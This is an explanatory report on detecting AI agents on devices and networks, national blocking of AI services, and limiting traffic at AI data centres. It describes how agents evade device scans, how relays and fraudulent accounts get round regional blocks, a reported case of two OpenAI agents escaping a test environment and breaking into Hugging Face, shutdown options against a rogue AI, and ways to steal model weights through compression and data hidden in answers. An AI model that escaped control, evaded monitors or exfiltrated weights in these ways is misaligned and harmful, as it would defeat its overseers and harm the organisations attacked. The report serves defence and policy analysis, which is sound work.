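In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming card, which then cost under $2,500. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Open models also trail by more in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about four months overall in May 2026 and at six to seven months for cyberattack skills in October.

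A developer with a good graphics card can therefore already use a coding agent for routine work without any agent-to-model traffic. An ordinary office laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot hold either of the two Qwen models at the sizes reported, so an employer that manages its devices can use its inventory to find the machines with enough memory and check those first.

### Searching the device instead

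Agent Detector, the free Windows program that Canale and Soulis published in November 2026, looks for agents on the laptop itself. Windows starts it every hour with full system rights. It lists running programs and their connections, recent DNS answers, installed software, AI tool settings and traces of programs that ran earlier. The median scan took 0.15 seconds, and the program sends nothing over the network during a scan.

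Commercial agents are fairly easy to find this way. On the test laptop, Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including its program file, its settings folders, an editor extension and the date of its last activity. A home-made Python agent left only a connection to a model service and a command shell. An inventory of installed software would have listed Python but not the agent.

The program therefore combines weak clues. Its main rule for home-made agents looks for a process that connects to a model service and has started a command shell, directly or through another process. Another rule reports a setting that directs model calls to an address missing from the catalogue, which can reveal an unlisted relay. A third looks for local models by the ports and libraries that common model software uses.

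When the scan finds an unapproved agent, the user sees a window about the policy with a request to acknowledge it, but nothing is blocked. Canale and Soulis argue that an organisation that blocks tools it cannot yet see will push staff towards personal devices and lose the visibility it had. They leave blocking to firewalls and to software that controls which programs may run. This suits their main case, the employee who does not know the rule, but does little against someone who knows it and dismisses the window every hour.

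### A twin for every agent

All of these rules depend on a list of known services and programs. Security products can already detect unknown malware by its behaviour, without such a list, but Canale and Soulis argue in four steps that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agents.

1. What an observer can record about a running program p has two parts. Its identity, ι(p), consists of names: the product, the publisher, the address of the server it contacts. Its behaviour, β(p), is everything else, such as the processes it starts and the number, length, timing and volume of its connections.
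2. Some programs are behavioural twins, meaning that β(a) = β(b) although ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Take an agent that contacts a model every few seconds and passes commands to an open shell. If its author replaces the model's address with that of a package index, the result is an ordinary automation script that behaves in the same way.
3. A detector f that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both twins, so it must return the same answer: f(a) = f(b).
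4. If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either flags both and is wrong about b, or flags neither and misses a.

The third and fourth steps follow from the definitions, as the paper acknowledges: "The statement is trivial, and that is its point." The second step is open to dispute, particularly how often real software comes close to being an agent's twin. Developers' machines have many candidates. Installing a package with npm, the standard tool for JavaScript, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands in a shell. A code editor with a built-in terminal does both throughout the day.

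Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their argument is limited because real agents may differ from real automation in ways that a more detailed detector could use. A model sends its answer as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the answer ends. The argument does not rule out a detector based on these behaviours. Studies of encrypted traffic suggest that the streaming pattern is distinctive, although none of them measured how often ordinary software produces a similar pattern.

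Even a perfect behavioural detector would not show an employer which agents are approved, because an approved coding agent and an analyst's unapproved one may do exactly the same things. Only the identity of the program or service distinguishes them. On a managed laptop, the scan can usually read that identity directly, which is simpler than inferring it from packet timing.

### The test on one workstation

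To compare the methods, Canale and Soulis ran 24 small test cases on one laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. Twelve were synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real model service open and sent it a request every five seconds while running harmless shell commands. Three were AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. The other nine were ordinary workloads, namely three twins of the test agents, five developer tasks such as installing a package or building a program, and a loop that ran a version-control tool.

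They tested Agent Detector against three simpler detectors. The first compared program names with the catalogue. The second flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and a shell beneath it. The third applied the second detector's rule to every program. The table gives the majority outcome of the five runs with ordinary rights.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 |
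|---|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules wrongly flagged all three twins and the npm installation, which gives them a precision of about 70%. That figure depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Without the twins, each rule would have made one mistake and had a precision of about 90%. The broader rule also flagged two programs that were running on the laptop anyway, the code editor and the Windows desktop. They are better evidence than the constructed twins that the rule would raise false alarms in an office.

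The synthetic agents used invalid keys, so each request returned an error and no model responded. The test therefore did not cover the streaming pattern, which is the feature most likely to separate a real agent from its twin. The experiment shows that a simple rule about connections and shells fails, but it did not test a more detailed behavioural detector.

Agent Detector's perfect score also overstates how well it would work in use. Canale and Soulis corrected the program twice after seeing results from the same test. An early version flagged the version-control loop, and the next one missed all four agents whose providers share addresses with other sites. These five cases can therefore no longer show how the program handles new software. The test is also so small that the true precision could be as low as 74%. Each scan ran within seconds of the agent's start, when the evidence was fresh.

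In three further tests of known weaknesses, the program missed an agent behind an unlisted relay, an agent that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan, and an agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop. The company's gateway could have recorded the last two if they had called a listed provider from the office.

### When the evidence has expired

The six-minute test of four services on shared addresses showed that a scan can identify a connection to such a service only while Windows keeps the DNS answer containing the service's name. Windows keeps that answer for one to five minutes, even if the agent is still working.

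OpenAI's answers last at most 60 seconds. The scan could link an agent's open connection to OpenAI for 55 seconds in one trial, for 10 seconds in another and not at all in a third. In the main test, the scan missed the agent that called OpenAI in two of the five runs with ordinary rights, although each scan came soon after the agent started. For the other three providers tested, the link lasted two to five minutes.

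If an agent opens one connection and keeps it for an hour, the hourly scan has at most a 5 in 60 chance, or about 8%, of running while the name is still cached. For OpenAI, the chance is under 2%. The odds improve if another program looks up the same name, or if the agent closes idle connections and has to look the name up each time it reconnects. When the test agents did the latter, the scan found 31 open connections and linked 25 of them to a name. Providers with dedicated addresses, such as Anthropic, are not affected.

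### An agent that comes and goes

Many real agents hold a connection only while they wait for an answer. One test agent imitated them by calling Anthropic every ten seconds, closing the connection five seconds later and opening a new shell for each command. Agent Detector found it in three of five runs with ordinary rights and none of five with administrator rights.

More rights should not make an agent harder to find, and Canale and Soulis traced the difference to timing. Both the scans and the agent's calls came at nearly the same moments in every run. Over fifteen runs, the program found the agent in every run where the third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start, and missed it in the others, where that scan began up to a second later.

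They then left the agent running for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The program reported it in 15 scans, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 54%. The chance of at least one sighting in n scans, if each has an independent chance p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in three, five scans would find the agent 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of the time, though measurement uncertainty alone allows anything from 73% to 98%. These figures apply only to a provider with its own addresses. If the provider shares its addresses, a scan must find the connection and a shell at the same moment, which happened in 4 of the 40 scans. At that rate, five scans would find the agent 41% of the time.

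Scans on a working laptop may be far from independent. The program runs two minutes after the user logs on and then every hour, so if a regular job falls between two scans, every scan will miss it. Random scan times would solve this.

Repeated hourly scans would not help with agents that people use in bursts. If an analyst runs an agent for twenty minutes each morning, at most one of five hourly scans in a day can catch it. The one-in-three figure applies only while the agent is working.

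Agents also differ in how easily scans detect them. Suppose every scan detects the same third of a company's agents and misses the rest. The average chance of detection per scan is still one in three, but repeated scans will never find more than that third. If a company's records show that later scans keep finding the same agents and hardly any new ones, the remaining agents are either few or invisible to the method, and repeating the scan won't show which.

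Continuous recording would close part of the gap. Windows tools such as Sysmon can log each new process, each network connection and each DNS query together with the program that made it. A rule could flag any program that looks up a model service and then starts a shell, even if the program runs for only five seconds. The company would have to store and search much more data about its staff. Canale and Soulis did not test how well such a rule works.

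### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company that uses both a gateway and a device scan can use capture–recapture to estimate how many agents both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations when they cannot catch every animal.

Over one month, the gateway finds 120 agents and the device scan finds 90. Both lists include the same 45 agents, so the two methods together find 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different agents.

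Of the 90 agents that the scan found, the gateway also found 45, or half. If the scan's 90 are a fair sample of all the agents in the company, then the gateway found half of all agents as well. Its 120 are therefore half of the total:

total = gateway finds × device finds / finds by both = 120 × 90 / 45 = 240

This leaves 240 − 165 = 75 agents that neither method found. Even if every assumption held, chance would make the total uncertain. The usual formula gives a standard error of 20, so a reasonable range would be roughly 200 to 280.

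The most important assumption is that an agent's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. The estimate can still be accurate if only one method can find some of the agents. For example, agents that use a local model never appear in the gateway's log, but the calculation counts them correctly as long as the device scan finds the same share of them as of other agents.

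Agents that evade both methods make the estimate too low. Suppose the company has another 60 agents that run in outside clouds or use unlisted relays. Neither list contains them, so the three counts don't change and the estimate stays at 240, although the real total is 300. The estimate can extrapolate only to agents that had some chance of being found.

Less extreme cases push the estimate in the same direction. A commercial coding agent that someone uses all day in the office is easy for both methods to find, while a script that runs for seconds on a laptop at home is hard for both. The easy agents are then overrepresented in the overlap, which makes each method look more thorough than it is. If the overlap of 45 is one and a half times what chance would produce, the real total is 360, and 195 agents are unseen instead of 75.

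Errors in the lists can make the estimate too high instead. If 20 of the 120 agents on the gateway's list were actually chat programs that the device scan correctly excluded, the correct total would be 100 × 90 / 45 = 200. The estimate also rises if the team fails to match an agent that appears on both lists. This is an easy mistake to make because the gateway records a device and a destination, while the scan records a program and a user. The team should count one program used by one person as one agent, and cover the same weeks with both methods.

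Agents that evade both methods are common enough to expect, so the estimate of 75 missed agents is best read as a minimum, once the team has removed the false finds. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of its own customers, in which security teams knew of roughly a third of the AI in use. In the example, the two methods together would have found 165 of 240 agents, or 69%. That share is so much higher than the study's that an employer should question the estimate before feeling reassured by it.

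The company can test the estimate against a third source, its employees. It could pick 40 of them at random, promise that nobody will get into trouble, and go through their work with them to list the agents they use. People know about their cloud agents and short scripts even if no detector finds them. If the estimate is right, about 31% of the agents that these employees name should be missing from both lists. If half are missing, the company has many more than 75 unseen agents.

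## Applying network controls across a country

An employer can check doubtful figures by scanning its laptops or talking to its staff, but a government enforcing an AI rule nationwide manages almost none of the devices involved. It has to rely on internet providers to filter traffic, app stores to remove apps, and AI companies to refuse the country's users.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

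At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI refused visitors with Italian IP addresses, and Italian internet providers did not block anything. OpenAI reopened ChatGPT four weeks later after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

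Because the ban began suddenly, researchers could measure its effect on programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian users of the code-hosting site GitHub with users in other countries. The two groups' output had been very similar before the ban, but Italian output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate productivity loss of 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers at first produced more and better code without ChatGPT, although project-level output fell. The estimates differ too much to settle on one number, but all three studies found an effect within days, so many users must have lost access.

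Others tried to get around the ban. Google searches for VPNs jumped, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, but neither increase shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* notes that many companies forbid such tools on their devices and networks, so most of the evasion probably happened on personal devices and networks. This may also explain why the 2023 study found no drop on the first weekend, when programmers would mostly work from home. If so, the ban most affected people whose employers already controlled their computers.

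The Garante issued a similar order in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had told the regulator it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but its website reportedly stayed reachable. Italy could have ordered its internet providers to block the site's name and address. DeepSeek's models would still have been available, because DeepSeek publishes them openly and other companies host them under their own addresses.

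### China's filter and its mistakes

China filters traffic at its borders, partly with the same checks on DNS, IP addresses and SNI that an employer can use. A tunnel defeats these checks by hiding the true destination. Since November 2021, China has also blocked some tunnels based only on how their traffic looks. Mingshi Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the filter examines the first packet of data in a connection. It lets the connection through if the packet resembles a common protocol such as TLS or contains enough readable text. It treats much of the rest as suspect, because ordinary traffic rarely looks random from its first byte.

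Wu and colleagues ran this rule on live traffic at a university and estimated that it would block about 0.6% of normal traffic if China applied it everywhere. Suppose that one connection in 10,000 is a forbidden tunnel and that the rule catches every tunnel. Out of a million connections, it would block 100 tunnels and about 6,000 harmless connections, so 98% of the blocked connections would be mistakes. China reduces these mistakes by applying the rule only to certain address ranges, mostly at foreign data centres, and to about a quarter of the connections there, but this also lets many tunnels through.

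The rule also doesn't distinguish tunnels by purpose. It would block a company's harmless link to a foreign office but allow an agent to reach a foreign model over ordinary TLS through an unlisted relay.

### Kazakhstan's certificate

A state could read requests to AI services, as an employer's proxy does, if every citizen's device trusted the state's root certificate. Kazakhstan tried this in July 2019, when internet providers told customers to install a government certificate. Researchers found the network intercepting connections to a few dozen sites, mostly social networks and messaging services. The government stopped after some weeks and called the operation a test. In August, Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject the certificate even if the user had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020, and the browser makers rejected the new certificate too.

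Browser makers don't object when an employer installs certificates on its own laptops, which is technically almost identical to what Kazakhstan did. But Kazakhstan's citizens owned their devices and had little choice about the certificate. The browser makers' power to block such certificates depends on a few foreign companies making most of the browsers people use. That power is weaker in Russia, where Yandex's browser has accepted certificates from a state authority since 2022.

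### Companies that turn countries away

AI companies impose some restrictions themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places outside its list. A company can do this with a table that matches IP addresses to countries, but the address it checks belongs to the last machine on the path, so a user behind a VPN or a relay appears to be wherever that machine is.

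An IP address also doesn't show who owns a customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that Chinese companies kept reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The update extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, a rule that takes company records to enforce. In July 2026 the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* covered reports that ByteDance and Ant Financial had used overseas subsidiaries, Microsoft's Azure cloud and VPNs to reach Claude. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing the accounts involved.

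China may soon limit foreign access to its most advanced AI models. Officials have discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such a rule could cover models that run only on the companies' servers, but it could not withdraw models that people abroad have already downloaded.

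### Resold access and customer checks

A regional block achieves little by itself because people in the blocked region can buy access from resellers. A relay operator opens many accounts with an AI company, pools them and gives customers its own keys. Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays on 457 hosting networks in eight days of scanning, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). No hosting company had more than about 11% of the relays, so pressure on a few of them would not end the trade. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant of one Beijing office building, six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

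Team Cymru also found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to a cluster of 304 relays and uploaded about 14 TB in eight days. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading 81 GB and downloading 1.4 GB. The researchers thought this volume could fit large-scale automated querying, perhaps to train a competing model on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. But they could not read the prompts, and the ratio of uploads to downloads is weak evidence because coding agents resend the whole conversation with every call. Ordinary programmers behind a relay would also upload far more than they download.

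The AI company can read the prompts and compare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy coding agent could reach in a few days, so no single account needed to stand out. Anthropic says it found the campaigns through features that accounts shared, such as identical patterns, payment methods and timing, and traced them to particular companies partly through request metadata. Anthropic competes with all three companies and campaigns for stricter export controls, and outsiders can't check its attribution. Still, its account of how the resale works agrees with what Team Cymru measured from outside.

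AI companies have responded by checking customers more closely. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that this is harder than checking the customers who rent computers to train models, because those customers are few, large and easy to identify, while requests to a finished model come in huge numbers, often from programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes more on privacy. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing models in use and finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

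An identity check makes fraudulent accounts more expensive, but it cannot show whether a verified customer passes the service on to others. It also shuts out honest people who have no accepted document or don't want to give one to an AI company.

The American and Chinese governments both object to the relays. In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned Chinese developers about relays to foreign models, as Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. Its concerns included leaked private information and illicit trade in data. In September, American agencies warned about Chinese distillation campaigns.

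### Laws that make AI identify itself

A government could also require agents to declare themselves, which would help websites that can't recognise them. Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people who are conversing with AI. The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that interact directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

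Neither law clearly covers an agent that deals only with a web server, such as by loading a page or filling in a form, and the American ruling on Perplexity left the question open. The European rule would apply if the same agent opened a chat with a member of a shop's staff.

A general duty to identify agents would be easy to enforce against a few large operators, whose agents could carry the signed identities that some already use. It would be much less effective against an analyst's home-made agent or an operator abroad, because a website would have to detect the agent before the website could complain. Requiring every small script to register would burden people who do no harm. A better law would cover companies that offer agents to the public, and perhaps only for actions such as buying something or moving money.

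### Cutting off an agent

In July 2026, two OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, they were on the internet for more than four days before the attack, and one had been inside the company's systems for about two and a half days before it carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that they used stolen credentials and that, in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a public wiki. An internet provider would have had little to distinguish this traffic from ordinary use. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, blames the test environment's extremely lax security and says the agents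 did what their training had taught them.

OpenAI could stop these agents because it ran their models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the company's new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The company made that judgement after it knew about the attack, so it is weaker evidence than a test on a new incident would be.

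The harder case is an agent that nobody can switch off because it runs on machines its developer doesn't control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible responses in the order authorities would probably try them.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company running the agent | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
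| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run elsewhere |
| Shut down the building | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Order network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Authorities must reach many companies, and one missed connection is enough |
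| Cut the electricity | The utility or the government | Backup power takes over, or the agent runs abroad |

Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to compel a network disconnection "ill-suited, untested, or both" for a moderately dangerous agent whose hardware has been located. Sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than sites that could train one, because running a model takes much less computing power. They also concede that a shutdown order is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than authorities can detect it and issue the order.

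### Shutting down the internet

RAND, an American research organisation, has examined the most extreme case, a dangerous AI spreading around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and programs that would compete with the AI for computers or delete it. The pulses could cripple power grids and provoke nuclear retaliation, and the programs are speculative. An internet shutdown could work in three ways.

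The first approach targets the routing system, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers withdrew their route announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The American government would need to control nearly all of these carriers at once, and many are foreign. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks.

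Another method is to disable the root servers at the top of the domain name system. Twelve organisations operate them, and nine have headquarters in the United States, so these servers are the easier target. But other servers keep copies of the answers, so names would keep working for about a day. The AI could also use numeric addresses without looking up names, so the loss would hurt people more than the AI.

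Governments could instead physically disconnect cables and exchanges. There are more than 1,500 internet exchanges and 600 submarine cables, active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links between large companies would still carry some traffic. A complete physical disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

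All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from every infected machine without the internet to coordinate the work, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled with the same outage. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that preventing such an event matters most.

Disconnecting a single country is much easier than shutting down the whole internet. In January 2011, Egypt's government had the country's internet providers withdraw nearly all their routes, and most Egyptians were offline for five days. Cutting a country off might slow an AI trying to enter it from abroad, but it would not stop copies already inside.

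### A channel between governments

Network operators in one country can block an attacking address abroad, but only someone with authority over the machine can stop the agent, so governments have a practical reason to warn each other. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI risks, according to statements by both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they will also speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel may not exist yet, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

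Such a channel would need good evidence about who is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and attribution was a key need. Network records could mislead officials, because the visible address may belong to a rented server or a hacked company in a third country. The company that runs the model is better placed to identify the agent, so the two governments would need quick access to the companies as well as to each other.

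### What a national block costs

States have a strong case for some power over AI traffic. No employer or website can protect a whole population from a service that breaks the law, but a government can order every internet provider to block an attacking server at once. Orders also give regulators leverage. OpenAI changed how it treated Italian users within four weeks of an order, whereas a fine would have come only after years of litigation.

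The civil-liberties objection is partly about blocking errors, which are larger when a state makes them than when an employer does. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of addresses at Amazon and Google. Unrelated services failed, while Telegram stayed available to most users. Under European human rights law, such damage counts against the block. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of free expression after Turkey blocked all of Google Sites to suppress one website. It found another violation in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), where a block on one site's IP address also cut off an unrelated site. Blocking an AI service that uses a content-delivery network could easily cut off unrelated sites in the same way.

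The other part of the objection applies even if the filter makes no mistakes. A system that can block a banned chatbot can also block a newspaper, and its logs record who tried to reach either. Decryption would also let the state read what everyone asks. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the same court held that a duty to decrypt messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for all users. People in Italy could at least read why they had lost ChatGPT and see when it came back, but someone blocked by a national filter may never learn that the state was responsible.

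For ordinary regulation, an order to a named company is usually better than a filter on everyone's traffic, because a court can review it and it affects only that company's users. Filtering is easier to justify when it blocks a server that is attacking others, provided the order names the address, expires after a few days and gives anyone cut off by mistake a quick way to complain. Before an attack, governments would have to agree on these rules and on whom to call, since the agents at Hugging Face needed only days.

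## Using network limits and monitoring at AI data centres

The largest AI models run in a limited number of data centres with known operators, and each data centre's traffic crosses only a few links to the outside. Monitoring or limiting all of that traffic takes far less equipment than a national filter, which has to sort a whole population's traffic to find the small part that concerns AI. A developer can monitor or limit traffic on these links to stop thieves from copying its model. An inspector can monitor them, along with the links between the chips inside, to check whether an operator is obeying a rule about large training runs.

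### Making a model slow to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that weights are very large, unlike emails or source code. A developer might therefore cap the data leaving its servers at a level too low for the weights to get out. Unlike an agent gateway, which checks where traffic goes, this cap limits the total amount, including traffic to permitted destinations.

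The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the outbound rate. One terabyte (TB) is 8 trillion bits, so sending it out at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds.

| Outbound rate | 1 TB of weights | The same weights, compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
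| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

At the lowest rate, security staff have three months to notice an intruder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) adds that a theft lasting months or years may not be worthwhile, because the model may have lost its value by the time it is complete.

Anthropic had limits on the rate of outbound traffic in place by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls them "preliminary" and says they let the company block unusual outbound traffic. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be so low that even a thief with deep access to its systems would struggle to get the model weights out unnoticed. The full report gives no figure for the rate and adds that the company may one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The security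 standard it describes does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders working for those states.

The threat has grown since then. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing theft of its models among the areas needing rapid improvement. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that AI's growing hacking ability influenced the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's report.

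### What compression and customers do to the margin

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a thief could compress model weights by a factor of 16 to 100 by accepting damage that further training repairs. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-fold reduction would cut the transfer time from 93 days to 22 hours.

The evidence is better for the low end of that range. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a factor of 14, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they repaired with much less training, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits. For reductions of 100 times or more, they measured how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, but did not fully test how well the model still worked.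 The factor also depends on the starting point: if the terabyte already stores each parameter in 4 bits, compressing to 1.15 bits shrinks it only 3.5 times.

A cap on outgoing data must leave enough capacity to serve customers. Brown and colleagues assume a 3.6 TB model and 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text, or 3 TB a day in total. A cap just large enough for this traffic would let a thief copy out the whole model in 29 hours if the thief could use all the capacity. If each user also received one image a day, the traffic would be about 50 times larger.

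A thief who hides data inside ordinary answers can use only part of the capacity. Brown and colleagues estimate the time as

days = size of compressed weights / (daily data per account × number of accounts × share of each answer that can hide data)

The researchers assume that the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what each receives. With text alone, stealing the weights would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days if they were compressed 32 times. With one image per user per day, it would take 118 days uncompressed or 3.7 days compressed. The researchers also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so the chance of going unnoticed is 0.999 raised to the number of days. For text alone, compression raises that chance from 0.2% to 83%. The daily rate is a guess, and the researchers acknowledge that it ignores how heavier activity might attract more attention.

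Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues try to close this hidden channel by recomputing the answers. A model chooses each token with the help of a pseudo-random number, so a separate, trusted server with the same model, prompt and random seed should make nearly the same choices. Hidden data would change some of these choices, but rounding differences between computers also change a few, and the check has to tolerate those. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, this tolerance left a thief less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.01% in its list of results but 1% in its abstract. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

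This protection weakens as the service grows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 0.5% to a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. The remaining leak is about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out 1 TB in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the attacker controls every answer. Software that makes a model's arithmetic exactly repeatable could remove most of the tolerance, and DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

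Developers can also shrink legitimate traffic, which lets them lower the cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) losslessly compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of its size. Packaging takes up even more of the traffic than text does, as Cankaya and colleagues estimate that streaming adds about 200 bytes to each token. Developers could add this packaging after the text has passed the cap. Padding that hides answer lengths from eavesdroppers should also be added at that point, because stolen data could be hidden in random filler inside the protected zone.

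Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also propose that the strongest models answer only yes-or-no questions from a weaker model, which writes the reply. Ten such answers closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, the weaker model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so the strong model's knowledge added little. With this protection, users would lose much of the strong model's advantage.

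### Telling a training run from ordinary service

The second use is checking compliance with rules based on training compute. The EU AI Act, as Ansari notes, presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. An international agreement might set a similar limit, and its parties would want to check each other's data centres.

Training a model and serving it to users produce different traffic between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model. Groups of chips each hold a copy, process different data, and then combine their updates to the weights so that the copies stay identical. This sends regular bursts of data, comparable in size to the model, across the whole cluster. When chips serve users, a small group can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests alone. Traffic within the group is heavy, but the traffic in and out of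 it is mostly prompts and answers.

A network tap, a device that copies passing data, could therefore reveal a training run from the volume and rhythm of traffic between groups. Capping those links would make the run impractical. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes 2 bytes. Each training step requires a group to exchange about 2 TB, which takes 4.4 hours over a link capped at 1 gigabit per second. A run of 100,000 steps would last about 50 years. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second for users, with 200 bytes of packaging each, needs only 160 megabits per second, well under the cap.

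The cap is much less effective if training needs less communication. If groups exchanged corrections once every 500 steps, the exchanges in this example would take 37 days in total. Researchers are developing such methods to train models across distant sites, so an agreement would have to lower its caps as the methods improve.

Some training also resembles running a model for users, because in reinforcement learning a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Ansari raises the broader problem that developers increasingly gain capability by using more computation when a model is run. A model trained below the limit might then match one trained above it, and no check on training traffic would reveal this.

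### Recomputing samples to check a declaration

Traffic volume can suggest that training took place, but not which model the operator trained or whether the run matched what the operator declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence that could settle these questions: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for months.

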